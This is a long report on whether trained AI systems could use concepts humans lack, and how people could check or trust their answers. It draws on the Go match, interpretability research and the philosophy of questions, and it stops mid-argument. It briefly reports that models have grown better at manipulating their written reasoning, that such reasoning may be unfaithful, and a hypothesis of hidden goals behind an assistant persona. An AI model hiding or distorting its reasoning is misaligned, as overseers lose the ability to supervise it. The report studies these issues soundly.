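# When AI Reasons in Concepts Humans Lack: Interpreting and Trusting Its Answers

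## What is the concern?

Developers train most current artificial intelligence (AI) systems instead of writing out rules for them. Engineers set up a large network of adjustable numbers, and an automatic procedure changes the numbers repeatedly until the network's outputs score well. Distinctions that improve the score tend to remain, whether or not people also make them. A *concept* is a way of sorting things or situations that a mind or a model can use in reasoning, so a trained system could have concepts that people lack. Its answers might then be correct, but people would be unable to say what the answers were based on and would have little evidence for deciding whether to believe them.

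### Move 37

The usual example comes from Go, a board game in which two players place stones to control more territory than each other. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's London laboratory DeepMind, played five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles, and won four. In *From games to biology and beyond*, DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis (2026), explains that the program first learned which moves were plausible from games by human experts. It then played hundreds of thousands of games against itself, reinforcing the strategies that won. During a match it searched only the most promising lines of play and chose the move most likely to lead to a win.

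Move 37 of the second game made the match famous. *The sadness and beauty of a computer that plays Go* (Snell, 2016) quotes a Wired report that AlphaGo left a group of stones in the lower half of the board and placed a black stone elsewhere, just beneath a single white one. The commentators could not judge the move. Fan Hui, the European champion, said he had never seen a human play one like it. According to Hassabis, professionals first took it for a mistake, but about a hundred moves later the stone was exactly where AlphaGo needed it. Google DeepMind quotes Lee as saying that the move changed his mind about the program, which he had thought of as a machine for calculating probabilities.

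People eventually saw what the move achieved, but they could not explain it as a Go teacher would, by naming a pattern or principle that tells a student when to play that way again. Knowing that the move helped a hundred moves later in one game does not give a student that guidance.

Move 37 is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. Google put the chance that a human would play it at 1 in 10,000, and gave the same figure for Lee's move 78 in the fourth game, which he won. Since a human found an equally improbable move in the same week, rarity alone does not show that a move came from a machine's concept. The match also does not establish that AlphaGo had any general concept behind move 37, because the program also searched ahead, and a search can find a good move without any reusable idea behind it. Move 37 illustrates the concern, but it is harder to say whether it is an actual instance.

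### Knowledge without understanding

Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, also became interested in the subject after hearing a conference talk about a Go program. In *How the Enlightenment Ends*, published in The Atlantic in June 2018, he wrote that the talk left him wondering about machines that acquire knowledge through their own processes and apply it to ends for which there may be "no category of human understanding". He asked whether AlphaGo's moves were beyond the human brain, or whether people could learn them now that a machine had demonstrated them.

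Kissinger also imagined a driverless car that had to choose between killing a grandparent and killing a child. He thought that the car, if asked for its rationale, could truthfully answer either "I don't know" or "You would not understand". These are different failures, though he presented them together. In the first, the system cannot report its reasons, but someone else might still discover them and find them quite ordinary. The second is worse, because a person could read all the reasons and still not understand them.

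Other parts of the 2018 essay have held up less well. Kissinger wrote that AI establishes its own objectives, but the program in his main example had only one objective, winning, which was part of the game. In *What Begins After the End of the Enlightenment?*, the philosopher Yuk Hui (2019) read the essay mainly as a call for a new philosophy, now that technology rooted in Enlightenment thought was overtaking the philosophy it came from.

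At the Council on Foreign Relations' *Malcolm and Carolyn Wiener Annual Lecture on Science and Technology* (2021), Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, described halicin, an antibiotic. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) found it by having neural networks search some 100 million compounds for one that would work and would differ from existing drugs. Kissinger, who had written a book on AI with Schmidt and Daniel Huttenlocher, commented that the researchers knew halicin worked but did not know why. Schmidt then imagined a future computer that is told only to work on physics, chooses dark energy and dark matter, and solves them in a way no human can understand.

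The two cases differ in how an answer can be checked. A laboratory can test whether halicin kills bacteria, regardless of where the suggestion came from. With dark matter, Schmidt stipulated that people would know they had the solution, but that assumption needs an argument. If nobody can follow the reasoning, people need another way to distinguish a solution from a mistake stated confidently, and he did not say what that would be.

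The best-known statement of the concern is *ChatGPT Heralds an Intellectual Revolution*, which Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher published in The Wall Street Journal in February 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release. They argued that Enlightenment science advanced by steps that others could test and teach, so understanding kept pace with knowledge, whereas AI produces results through a process that remains unknown. In their words, AI "furthers human knowledge but not human understanding".

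Kissinger and his two co-authors asked a chatbot for six references on Kissinger's thoughts about technology. One title was real but had the wrong date, and the other five were convincing fabrications. Kissinger was probably better placed than anyone to notice. They asked whether other people could develop an "interrogatory mode", a way to probe the truth and limits of a model's answers without knowing the answers beforehand. They did not claim to have one, but they were not arguing against using AI, because they thought AI and human reason together would discover more than human reason alone.

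The phrase "knowledge but not understanding" covers both harmless and worrying cases. In 2023 nobody could explain how ChatGPT produced the capital of France, but this troubled no one because anyone could check the answer in an atlas. Ignorance of the process starts to matter when people have no separate way to check the answer. It matters more if the answer, or the reason for it, depends on a distinction they do not have. The three authors wrote mostly about the unknown process. Explaining the harder problem of missing concepts requires some account of what is inside these systems.

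### Inside a language model

ChatGPT runs on a *language model*, a program that learns from a huge amount of text to predict the next word, or often the next piece of a word. Its developers then tune it with human feedback so that its output reads more like a helpful reply than a continuation of a web page. To write an answer, the model predicts a word, adds it to the text and predicts again.

As a model turns text into a prediction, its state at any point is a long list of numbers, z = (z₁, …, zₘ), called *activations*. A *representation* is a pattern in these activations that tracks some feature of the input and affects what the model does. Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) explain in *Xeno-Interpretability* that a pattern counts as a representation only if it follows some regularity across a range of contexts and plays a reproducible part in the computation. Drawing an arbitrary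 boundary through the space of possible states and naming the region isn't enough. One of their examples is refusal. Researchers found a direction in the activations of chat models (roughly, a fixed way of raising some numbers and lowering others) that is associated with declining a request. The models refused much less when the researchers removed this direction and more when they added it.

That experiment belongs to *interpretability*, research that tries to work out what a model's internal activity represents and does. Besides intervening on activations, researchers train probes, small classifiers that try to detect a feature from the activations. Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist at ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI, compares interpretability to neuroscience in *An Alien Mind* (2026). In his view, researchers can learn a lot about small mechanisms, but how the whole system works can't be described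 in a way people can fully understand.

Researchers also tend to look for concepts they already know. A probe needs labelled examples, and people can only label features they recognise. Pierucci and colleagues point out that in most interpretability work, researchers start from a property humans have named, such as truthfulness or sentiment, and then look for it. Repeatedly finding familiar concepts this way is therefore weak evidence that models contain nothing else, though it isn't evidence that they contain unfamiliar concepts either.

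The 2023 complaint that models give no account of how they reached an answer has since lost some of its force. Many models now produce *written reasoning*, also called a chain of thought, which is readable text that comes before the answer. Pachocki explains that OpenAI has relied on this text because the company rewards the outcome of the reasoning and tries not to grade the reasoning itself, so training gives models no direct incentive to hide anything. He also reports that the company can rely on it less and less, because the reasoning is now mixed with messages and tool use that do need supervision, the models have become better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing anything down.

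A readable explanation may not be *faithful*, meaning that it may not describe the process that produced the answer. Even a faithful explanation might not be enough, because written reasoning mostly uses human words. If a model's answer depends on a distinction humans have no word for, the text can at best describe it roughly.

### Human concepts and machine concepts

In 2022, Been Kim, a researcher at Google DeepMind, drew a diagram of two overlapping sets, the concepts humans have (H) and the concepts machines have (M). Human concepts that machines lack fall in H − M, and machine concepts that humans lack fall in M − H. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, put AlphaGo's move 37 in M − H. They suggest, with warranted caution, that AlphaGo may have recognised some pattern on the board, and that the general concept behind it is "yet to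 be understood".

A concept in M − H is a *machine-only concept*. It leaves that region once people learn it, as some chess grandmasters did with concepts from AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo. An *ungraspable concept* is a machine-only concept that no explanation or training could ever convey to a human. The diagram has no separate region for ungraspable concepts and can't show whether any exist.

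A machine concept that overlaps with a human one can still mislead people. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI found a single unit in a network whose activity matched fairly well whether a text was positive or negative, and it became known as the sentiment neuron. Hewitt and colleagues would rather write sentiment with a subscript M, as a reminder that the machine's version probably differs systematically from the human one. Someone who sees the familiar label will expect familiar behaviour, even in cases where the two concepts differ. A near-match like this doesn't startle people into noticing the difference, as Move 37 did.

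Hewitt and colleagues take as a premise how far human and machine concepts differ, giving examples but not trying to prove it. Pierucci and colleagues define the sets differently. Their H is a subset of M, containing only the representations in a particular model that people can adequately relate to their own concepts. They want to study the remainder, X = M \ H. This definition leaves out human concepts that the model lacks. It suits the question of how much of one model people can understand. Kim's definition includes the concepts each side lacks, which makes it better for thinking about teaching, and this report uses H and M in her sense from here on.

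### Four meanings of "alien"

Discussions of AI often use the word "alien" for all of this, and for a good deal besides. Pierucci and colleagues separate four uses.

Sometimes the term refers to abilities. Pachocki uses it to mean that machine intelligence comes from a process very different from the one that produced ours, and that it surpasses people in some ways and differs in others, so no single scale measures it. Unusual ability doesn't have to involve unusual concepts. A chess program that beats everyone by looking further ahead could be using only concepts its opponents would recognise.

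Sometimes the word refers to goals. One hypothesis about language models is that the helpful assistant people talk to is a character played by an underlying system with its own, perhaps inscrutable, aims. That would be a serious problem, but people may still be able to describe a system's goals in ordinary language even if its makers never intended them.

A third use concerns ideas that people were unlikely to have. Artiles and colleagues, whose work Pierucci and colleagues discuss, use the phrase "alien space of science" to mean coherent research directions that existing research communities would probably not come up with. Once somebody states such an idea, scientists can evaluate it like any other.

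Pierucci and colleagues propose looking for something stronger, which they call xeno-representations. These are distinctions that a model represents and uses but that people have no adequate concept to express. One of their illustrations is a hypothetical internal feature that responds to a deceptive promise in a conversation, a deceptive cadence in music, an exception that changes how a legal rule reads, and a late branch that changes the result of a computer program. A person would describe these cases as "violated expectations", but the model might be grouping them by something more exact, which that phrase only approximates. Researchers could locate the feature, switch it on and off, and predict the effects without being able to say what distinction it represents. All the paper's examples are invented, and Pierucci and colleagues treat the existence of such features in real models as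 an open empirical question.

The difference between an unlikely idea and an inexpressible concept matters for trust. People can judge an unlikely idea for themselves once it is explained, but an inexpressible concept can be explained only in part, so they also have to rely on other grounds, such as how the system has performed before.

It is still unclear which of the two move 37 was, and Kissinger's question about whether people could learn such moves has only a partial answer. Professionals now train daily with Go programs such as KataGo and reproduce the moves they suggest, according to Digital Watch's *How AI changed the way Go players think*, and the top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, matches the AI's choice more than 37% of the time. People can therefore play many of the machine's moves, but the matching rate doesn't show whether they know its reasons, if it has any that could be stated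 in a sentence.

From here on, this report is mainly about unlikely ideas and inexpressible concepts. It covers abilities and goals where they affect whether anyone can check an answer. The problem can also start with the question. People may be able to ask a question whose answer they can't verify, or one whose wording leaves unclear what would count as an answer. There may also be questions they can't express at all.

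## When is a question beyond human definition?

Whether a question can be beyond human definition depends on what it takes to define one. Linguists and philosophers of language fairly standardly define a question by its possible answers. In 1958 the Australian philosopher C. L. Hamblin proposed that "knowing what counts as an answer is equivalent to knowing the question". Someone who understands "Is it raining?" knows that "yes" and "no" count as answers and that "Paris" doesn't.

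Hamblin later turned this into a theory on which the meaning of a question is the set of its possible answers. Charles Cross and Floris Roelofsen, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Questions*, object that the theory doesn't explain which responses count as possible answers. If someone asks who is coming to dinner, the reply might be "Paul is coming", "only Paul and Nina are coming", "some girls from my class are coming" or "I don't know". Hamblin's theory accepts only the first, and it is unclear why it excludes the others.

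The Dutch philosophers Groenendijk and Stokhof, in *On the Semantics of Questions and the Pragmatics of Answers* (1984), avoided the problem by counting only complete answers. On their account, a question divides all the ways the world could be into non-empty groups, with each possibility in exactly one group. Mathematicians call this a *partition*. "Is it raining?" makes two groups. "Who is coming to dinner?" makes four if Paul and Nina are the only possible guests: nobody, only Paul, only Nina, or both. Defining a question therefore means being able to say which answers compete.

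At one extreme, all the possibilities fall into a single group, as with "Is it either raining or not raining?" Groenendijk and Stokhof keep this trivial question in their mathematics, though they doubt it is a proper question. At the other extreme, every possibility has its own group. They suggest phrasing this question, which covers everything there is to ask, as "What is the world like?"

### A device with four states

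Suppose a device can be in any of four states. It has a lamp and gives off a faint hum. An AI that monitors the device outputs the word "dax" in states 1 and 3.

| State | Lamp | Hum | AI's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | green | wavering | dax |
| 2 | green | steady | not dax |
| 3 | red | wavering | dax |
| 4 | red | steady | not dax |

Four states have 15 partitions, and so 15 possible questions. The device's owner has noticed nothing but the lamp, so she can only tell {1,2} from {3,4}. She can define two of the questions, the trivial one and the one about the lamp. The other 13 would require her to separate states that seem the same to her. The gap grows quickly with the number of states. Ten states have 115,975 partitions, and someone who could tell only five groups of states apart could define 52 of them.

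Now the AI outputs "dax", which means the device is in state 1 or state 3. If the four states are equally likely, this halves the possibilities, so it provides as much information as the lamp's color would. But the owner learns nothing in her own terms, because the lamp is green in one of the two remaining states and red in the other.

She could still make money from it. Suppose the device has two buttons. The left one pays a pound in states 1 and 3, and the right one pays a pound in states 2 and 4. On her own she wins half the time, whatever she does with the lamp. If she presses left whenever she sees "dax" and right otherwise, she wins every time.

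If the AI had to use her vocabulary, it would output "green" instead of "dax". With equally likely states, this translation would be wrong half the time, and she would soon stop trusting it. But if states 1 and 4 each occurred 45% of the time and states 2 and 3 each occurred 5%, "green" would be right in 90% of the cases where the AI used it. She would then have a familiar word that usually fits, much like the sentiment neuron's label, but is wrong in one of the rare states.

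The partition account is an idealisation, because some questions have answers that can be true together. Cross and Roelofsen describe a successor, *inquisitive semantics*, that counts any response as an answer if it resolves the issue, so answers may overlap. For example, someone who wants to know just one true thing out of three may accept any of several compatible answers. If overlapping answers are allowed, the device's four states support 114 questions instead of 15. The owner can still define only two, so her limitation doesn't come from the choice of theory.

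### Teaching the missing distinction

The owner may not be stuck with two questions. Suppose she watches the device on several occasions while the AI labels each one "dax" or "not dax". She sees that a green lamp sometimes goes with "dax" and sometimes doesn't, so the word can't refer to the lamp. This is evidence that she is missing a distinction, though she doesn't yet know what it is. She checks other features and finds that the device's hum wavers in every case labelled "dax". She can then sort new cases without the AI.

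This one lesson lets her define all 15 questions. Groenendijk and Stokhof define an operation that lays one partition over another and keeps the dividing lines of both. Laying the hum partition over the lamp partition separates all four states. If she had instead learned only to tell state 1 from the rest, she still couldn't tell states 3 and 4 apart, and she could define only five questions. The value of a new concept therefore depends on how it divides the states that a person's existing concepts group together.

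Labelled examples can work only if she can perceive the difference in some form. If the hum were too high for human ears, the two kinds of green-lamp case would seem identical to her, and even a thousand labels wouldn't help. With a microphone and a dial, she could tell them apart, but she would know the distinction as the position of a needle rather than as a sound. The device example doesn't settle whether there are distinctions that no example, instrument or explanation could convey to a person.

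### Bromberger's two predicaments

The owner at least knew something was missing. People often don't, and a distinction the MIT philosopher Sylvain Bromberger drew in the 1960s shows why. He described two situations in which someone can ask a question but can't answer it.

In a *p-predicament* (the p stands for "puzzle"), a person believes that a question has a right answer but can think of none that she would accept. According to MIT News' *Professor Emeritus Sylvain Bromberger, philosopher of language and science, dies at 94*, Bromberger thought that most good scientific questions start this way and that "why" questions are the clearest examples. In a *b-predicament*, the person has no way to formulate the right answer, so she couldn't reach it just by revising what she already believes.

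A person can be in either predicament without the other. A man who has looked for his keys everywhere he can think of is in a p-predicament. But the keys may be in a coat he ruled out by mistake, in which case the right answer is one he can already conceive of.

Some physicists of the later nineteenth century were in the reverse position when they asked what keeps the sun hot. Hermann von Helmholtz and Lord Kelvin thought the sun released heat as it slowly contracted under its own gravity. They had an answer they could accept, so they weren't in a p-predicament, but the right answer, nuclear fusion, was beyond them because nobody yet had the concept of an atomic nucleus. Geologists had more reason to be puzzled, since they thought the Earth was older than a sun heated by contraction could be.

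The physicists' position seems more dangerous than being puzzled, because someone satisfied with a wrong answer has little reason to keep looking. If an AI had told Kelvin about fusion, he would have had to give up an answer that satisfied him for one he couldn't yet understand.

The case also counts against Hamblin. Kelvin surely understood the question of what keeps the sun hot, though he couldn't have listed fusion as a possible answer. Paul Edwards's encyclopedia entry *Why?* makes a similar point about someone who asks what the meaning of life is without any idea what a relevant answer would look like. That person might later fall in love for the first time and exclaim that he now has the answer. Edwards concludes that a question can be meaningful even if the person asking it doesn't know what a possible answer would be.

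*Hamblins zweites Fragen-Postulat aus inferentialistischer Sicht* (2014), a German paper, keeps Hamblin's principle only in a heavily modified form and concludes that understanding a question is a matter of degree. This fits Kelvin better than saying he either understood his question or didn't. He couldn't list the candidate answers, but he could state conditions that any right answer had to meet, such as accounting for how much heat the sun gives off. Similarly, long before she noticed the hum, the device's owner could ask why the left button sometimes pays when the lamp is green. People can therefore partly understand a question whose answers they can't yet formulate.

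### Uncheckable, underspecified and inexpressible questions

An AI's answer can fail people in different ways, depending on what was wrong with their grip on the question.

An *uncheckable question* is one that people can state exactly but whose answer they cannot verify themselves. One example is whether chess ends in a win for White, a win for Black or a draw if both sides play perfectly. Anyone who has learned the game can define these three answers, but nobody could play through enough games to verify which is correct. A question can be hard to settle without being vague. The Riemann hypothesis, which concerns prime numbers, has been a precise yes-or-no question since Bernhard Riemann posed it in 1859. Similarly, if an AI answers that chess is a draw, people know exactly what they are being asked to believe, but they cannot tell whether it is true.

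"Why do birds fly south for the winter?" has a different defect. Cross and Roelofsen describe the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's account, in which a why-question has three parts: the fact to explain, a set of alternatives to it, and the kind of reason wanted. Someone might want to know why birds, rather than mammals or reptiles, fly south, or why birds fly south rather than north or west. An answer to one of these questions may be useless for the other. In van Fraassen's view, someone who hasn't fixed the alternatives hasn't yet asked a particular why-question. People who ask why may also want different kinds of reason, such as a cause, a purpose or a justification.

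An *underspecified question* is one that people can ask but whose wording leaves open what would count as an answer. Suppose a patient asks an AI why a hospital refused her an operation. The AI might correctly report that her form arrived late, when she wanted to know whether the refusal was fair. Fact-checking the answer wouldn't reveal this problem. The AI has to choose an interpretation of the question, and if it doesn't say which one it chose, the patient may not notice that there were others.

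Sometimes answering a question requires a decision rather than a missing fact. Groenendijk and Stokhof's later handbook chapter *Questions* contrasts "What are we having for dinner tonight?" with "What shall we have for dinner tonight?" The second usually invites suggestions, so its possible answers are things people might do. A city council that asks an AI which housing policy is best is partly asking this second kind of question. If the reply looks like a factual finding, the council may not notice that the AI has chosen among goals on its behalf.

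Even a fully specified why-question may have no answer. In van Fraassen's example, ten people have untreated syphilis and only one of them, John, develops paresis, a late complication. If chance alone decides who gets it, nothing explains why John did and the other nine didn't. But if Bill and Sarah never had syphilis, John's syphilis explains why he got paresis and they didn't. An AI that always supplied a reason would have to invent one for the first question, which it should reject instead.

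An *inexpressible question* is one whose possible answers differ in ways that people have no concepts to state. Nobody can give a current example in full, since stating the possible answers would show that people can express them, so the clearest examples are in the past. In 1850 doctors sometimes transfused blood between people, and some patients recovered while others died. Doctors could ask whether a particular transfusion would kill the patient, but not whether the donor's blood group was compatible with the patient's, because nobody sorted blood that way until Karl Landsteiner discovered, around 1900, that serum from some people makes the red cells of others clump together.

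Suppose doctors in 1850 had an AI that sorted people into the blood groups under four meaningless names and listed which groups could safely be paired for transfusion. They would have saved lives by following the list. But if the AI had begun to sort people by something else, the doctors could have found out only through deaths. They also couldn't have challenged a classification or worked out what it implied for a treatment the list didn't mention. If they had asked the AI to explain the groups in the medical language of the time, it might have called one group's blood "strong", which would have suggested many things that weren't true.

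One question can have more than one of these defects. Suppose a chemist asks an AI which of two molecules is the more promising drug. "Promising" is underspecified, and the AI may settle its meaning by using a distinction that no chemist has. The question and answer are both in ordinary English, but the AI has answered a more specific question that the chemist could not express. People seem more likely to encounter inexpressible questions this way than through an AI announcing that it has found one.

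### Does the output count as an answer for us?

Groenendijk and Stokhof distinguish two senses of "answer". In the semantic sense, an answer is one group in a partition, whether or not anyone can tell the groups apart. "It is in {1,3}" is in this sense an answer to a question about the hum, even if no human has ever noticed the hum. This helps answer the objection that an output like "dax" isn't an answer to anything unless somebody can ask the question.

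But they regard this as a limiting case. They think people ask questions to fill gaps in their information, so whether a statement answers a question also depends on what the questioner already knows. A statement is a complete answer for her if adding it to her information leaves only one group of the partition, and a partial answer if it rules out at least one group that was still open. Before the owner learns about the hum, her only proper question is about the lamp. "Dax" leaves both green and red open, so for her it isn't even a partial answer.

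The same word can also answer a question for her if she already knows what it goes with. Suppose states 2 and 3 never occur, and she has learned from long experience that "dax" always goes with a green lamp. If she is in another room and the AI sends her "dax", she knows that the lamp is green. That fully answers her question, though she still has no idea that the AI is tracking a hum. Similarly, once she knows that the left button pays on "dax", the word answers the question "Which button pays?"

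If she borrows the AI's word "dax" and understands it only as "whatever the AI calls dax", her question "Is it dax?" is about the AI's outputs and not about the device. If a fault made the AI output "dax" in state 2, the true answer to her question would be yes.

One reply to this draws on the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who couldn't tell an elm from a beech. He argued that he still meant elms when he said "elm", because he relied on other speakers who could tell them apart. Perhaps the owner can likewise mean the real distinction by "dax" and wonder whether the AI has got it wrong. That seems right, but people who borrow the word "elm" can consult many botanists, who can correct one another. The owner's only expert on "dax" is the system whose answer she wants to check.

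In *Knowing the Answer*, Jonathan Schaffer argues that to know where the car is parked, someone must know the relevant fact *as* the answer to that question, not just know a fact that happens to be the answer. By this standard, the owner knows that the left button pays as the answer to which button pays, but she doesn't know what state the device is in, however often she wins.

An answer to a question that nobody can state counts as an answer for people only if it also settles a question they can state. Often it will, and that second question will often be practical, such as which button to press or whether a transfusion is safe. But people then depend on a link between the two questions that they don't understand. If somebody rewires the buttons to pay according to the lamp, an owner who knows about the hum can soon work out what has changed. An owner who knows only that "dax" used to mean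 "press left" will see that she has started to lose, but she won't be able to tell whether the AI or the device is at fault.

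## Could there be concepts that no human can grasp?

The device's owner could learn the distinction behind "dax" by ear or with an instrument, but no such help could teach anyone a concept that no human can grasp. Philosophers argued about whether such concepts could exist decades before language models, and some concluded that the idea makes no sense.

### Truth and translation

The best-known argument against the idea comes from the American philosopher Donald Davidson's *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974). Davidson attacked the claim that people from different cultures or periods might have *conceptual schemes*, or systems of categories, so different that one person's beliefs have no counterpart in another's. He noticed that people who made this claim kept explaining the foreign scheme in their own language. For example, the linguist Benjamin Lee Whorf said the Hopi language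 contained a metaphysics too alien to be "calibrated" with English, but he used English to convey what Hopi sentences meant.

Davidson ties conceptual schemes to languages, so that two people have different schemes only if nobody can translate one's language into the other's. He then asks whether something could be a language even if we could never translate it. A quick answer is no, because any evidence that we can't interpret an activity is also evidence that it isn't speech. Davidson believed this, but he wanted to argue for it rather than just assert it.

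If we can't identify a language by whether it can be translated, we need some other test. Davidson found that other philosophers' proposals came down to two metaphors. In one, a conceptual scheme *organises* the world or our experience of it. But people can only organise something that has parts, as a closet has shoes and shirts, and a language that picks out familiar parts would be much like ours. In the other, a scheme *fits* experience, meaning all the evidence there could ever be. Davidson argued that a theory that fits all possible evidence is just a true theory, so an alien scheme would have to be "largely true but not translatable".

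Davidson then asks whether we understand truth apart from translation. The logician Alfred Tarski had proposed a test for theories of truth, called Convention T. For every sentence of a language, the theory must yield a statement of the form "*s* is true if and only if *p*", where *s* names the sentence and *p* translates it into the language we are using. For German, one such statement is "'Schnee ist weiss' is true if and only if snow is white". Davidson thought this test embodied our best intuition about how we use the concept of truth. Because the test relies on translation, he concluded that we do not understand truth apart from translation, and so cannot make sense of a language that is true but untranslatable.

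A chain of interpreters wouldn't solve this problem. Someone might claim that Saturnian can be translated into English and Plutonian into Saturnian, but that Plutonian can't be translated into English. Davidson asks how we would know that the Saturnian speaker was translating Plutonian. If he told us so, we would have to wonder whether we had understood him correctly. The same doubt would arise if we used one AI to interpret another, stranger one.

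Davidson's argument about partial failures of translation rests on how we interpret what other people say. If a friend with good eyesight looks at a ketch and admires "that handsome yawl", he probably sees the boat correctly but uses the word "yawl" differently than we do. We can draw such conclusions only by assuming that he is right about most things. When someone still seems to differ from us, no evidence can force us to attribute the difference to his concepts rather than his beliefs. Davidson concludes that we could never be in a position to judge that others had concepts radically different from our own.

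Davidson's argument is only a limited obstacle to machine-only concepts. He accepts that one language may have a word that no expression in another matches, and he thinks we can understand such a gap when most of the rest translates. "Dax" was a gap of this kind. He mainly wanted to rule out a scheme that differs from ours completely, and a language model that learned from human text is unlikely to differ that much. He also didn't conclude that everyone shares one scheme, because he thought that if we can't intelligibly call schemes different, we can't intelligibly call them the same either.

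The step about truth also looks doubtful for single words, because evidence that an output is correct can come before anyone has a good translation of it. Before the owner knew about the hum, she won every time by following "dax", so she had good evidence that the AI was getting something right. Davidson could reply that she did have a translation, "the left button pays". But if somebody rewired the buttons, that translation would fail, while the AI would still track the hum as accurately as before.

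### Minds above and below ours

Thomas Nagel, another American philosopher, replied to Davidson in *The View from Nowhere* (1986). *Nagel on Conceivability* (Edward, 2009) reconstructs the exchange. Nagel argued against the thesis that whatever exists must be something we could conceive of, now or eventually. He thought this "crazily self-important" at first sight, given how small a part of the universe we are.

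Nagel asks us to imagine people whose mental age stays at nine all their lives. There are truths they will never understand, because they can't acquire the concepts. There might be beings who exceed us by as much as we exceed those people, and we might be unable to understand some of what they do. We can state this possibility using only very general ideas, such as existence and truth. Nagel's opponents hold that these general ideas can't apply to anything beyond what our more specific ideas cover. He thinks they can, just as the general ideas of people with a mental age of nine apply to truths those people can't understand.

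Edward objects that Nagel only explains why it is natural to believe in truths beyond us. Nagel's opponents already know this, but they think they have a reason to give up the belief. Davidson's reason was Convention T, which Nagel doesn't discuss. Edward compares Nagel's argument to arguing against determinism by explaining why people find free will intuitive.

That seems a little harsh, because the example also shows what happens when somebody else uses Davidson's argument. If one of the nine-year-olds were a philosopher, he could argue that he has no understanding of truth apart from translation into his own language, and conclude that there are no truths his people couldn't state. Adults can see that he would be wrong. Anyone who makes the same argument for adults then has to explain why adults are better placed than he is.

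Edward's own example is a child who knows the rules of chess and is watching a game. One player resigns, and the other explains that she could have forced checkmate in four moves. The child can't follow the explanation, even with demonstrations on the board, and tests show that the child will only ever understand simpler cases. Yet the explanation uses only concepts the child already has, such as kings and moves. Edward uses this example to reconcile the two philosophers. Perhaps our language can express every truth that superior beings know, as Davidson held, but we can't understand some of the sentences.

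The chess case matters for AI because people could easily mistake its cause. If nobody can follow a model's answer, the model may have a concept that people lack, or the answer may combine familiar concepts in a way too long or intricate for people to follow. Only in the first case could there be a concept that no human can grasp.

The usual name for built-in limits on what a mind can grasp, *cognitive closure*, comes from the philosopher Colin McGinn's *Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?* (1989). A type of mind is cognitively closed to a property if the ways it forms concepts can't lead it to grasp that property. A monkey may be able to grasp properties that are closed to a rat, and we may be able to grasp some that are closed to a monkey, such as the property of being an electron. A property is no less real because a mind is closed to it, just as the invisible parts of the electromagnetic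 spectrum are as real as the visible part.

McGinn describes a mind that can form ideas only by copying what it perceives. It could never think about atoms, so it could not explain anything that depends on them, but it might still notice that something needed explaining. Such a mind would be permanently in both of Bromberger's predicaments, puzzled by a question whose answer it could not formulate. McGinn believes humans are in this position when they ask how the brain produces consciousness. Introspection can't give us the answer because it shows us conscious states but not how they depend on the brain.

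McGinn concedes that a long record of failure is only suggestive, and one of his own examples shows why. The seventeenth-century philosopher John Locke thought that the true science of matter was permanently beyond us because our senses limit our ideas of it. McGinn admits that Locke now looks wrong. Physicists got past the limits of their senses with instruments and mathematics, in ways Locke could hardly have foreseen.

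*Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure* (Vlerick and Boudry, 2017) argues that McGinn conflates two kinds of failure. People may be unable to produce the true theory of something, or they may have the true theory but be unable to grasp it intuitively. McGinn's evidence is mostly about bewilderment, which concerns intuitive grasp, but he concludes that people cannot produce the true theory. Quantum mechanics is a plausible example of the difference. Physicists use it to predict measurements very precisely, but many say they have no intuitive sense of what it describes.

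This lowers the standard for grasping a machine's concept. People needn't find it natural, as long as they can state it and reason with it. But having a file that contains the theory can't be enough, since then anyone who downloaded a model would grasp all its concepts.

### Does "in principle" help?

McGinn's comparison of rats, monkeys and people suggests that some minds can grasp more than others, and it would be a strange coincidence if no possible mind could grasp more than ours. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch claims instead that human explanation is universal, so people can understand anything that any other mind can explain.

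Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, explain this by analogy with computing. Early calculating machines could do only a few jobs each. A general-purpose computer can simulate any other computer if it has enough time and memory, so a better one is only faster or has more memory. If explanation works the same way, rats and monkeys are like the early machines, and humans have passed the threshold. A superior mind could think faster and remember more than we do, but it couldn't have a kind of understanding we lack. This would also explain why we are better placed than the nine-year-old philosopher, if his people never passed the threshold.

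Simulation has a precise meaning for computers, and mathematicians can prove that one machine simulates another. Nobody has produced a comparable definition or proof for explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi suppose that minds might fall into "explanatory complexity classes", within which each mind could understand the others, but they leave defining these classes to future work.

Even if human minds are universal, in the sense that they can in principle carry out any computation, a person could simulate a language model without understanding it. A model with 70 billion adjustable numbers needs roughly 140 billion multiplications and additions for each piece of a word. A clerk doing one a second by hand, without sleep, would take about 4,400 years to finish the first piece. The clerk could in principle do everything the model does, but would understand no more about its concepts than at the start.

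Lack of time can also keep people from understanding an explanation they could otherwise follow. Someone who reads 250 words a minute for eight hours every day will get through about 2.2 billion words in 50 years. No single reader could finish an explanation of ten billion words, even if each sentence were easy. McGinn's cognitive closure isn't meant to cover this case because, as Vlerick and Boudry point out, such a claim is about what is impossible in principle, not what people lack the time or resources to do. McGinn and Deutsch therefore disagree about what people could understand with unlimited time, which no one has.

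Notes and computers can make up for some of the shortage. If the child in Edward's example had a written tree of every possible reply, the child could check that each branch ended in checkmate, which would be good evidence that the win was there. But the child might still not see why the plan worked, or be able to find a similar plan in another game.

A different difficulty is that more powerful aids might change who is doing the understanding. A notebook clearly doesn't, but a brain implant that did most of the thinking might. Nagel was asking about beings with roughly our mental faculties, and on Edward's reading, a person whose faculties improved dramatically would no longer count as one of us. Allowing stronger aids makes Deutsch's claim easier to defend but less informative about what people can understand.

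When deciding whether to trust an AI, the useful question is what a trained person could learn in a working lifetime with ordinary tools. By that standard, some explanations are certainly too long to grasp, but it is much less certain that any single concept is out of reach.

### Counting the possible distinctions

Pierucci and colleagues give a counting argument that seems to settle the question. Let Z be the set of all possible states of a model's activations z = (z₁, …, zₘ). A *property* is any subset P ⊆ Z, and a state has the property exactly when it is in P. The set of all properties is the power set of Z, written 𝒫(Z).

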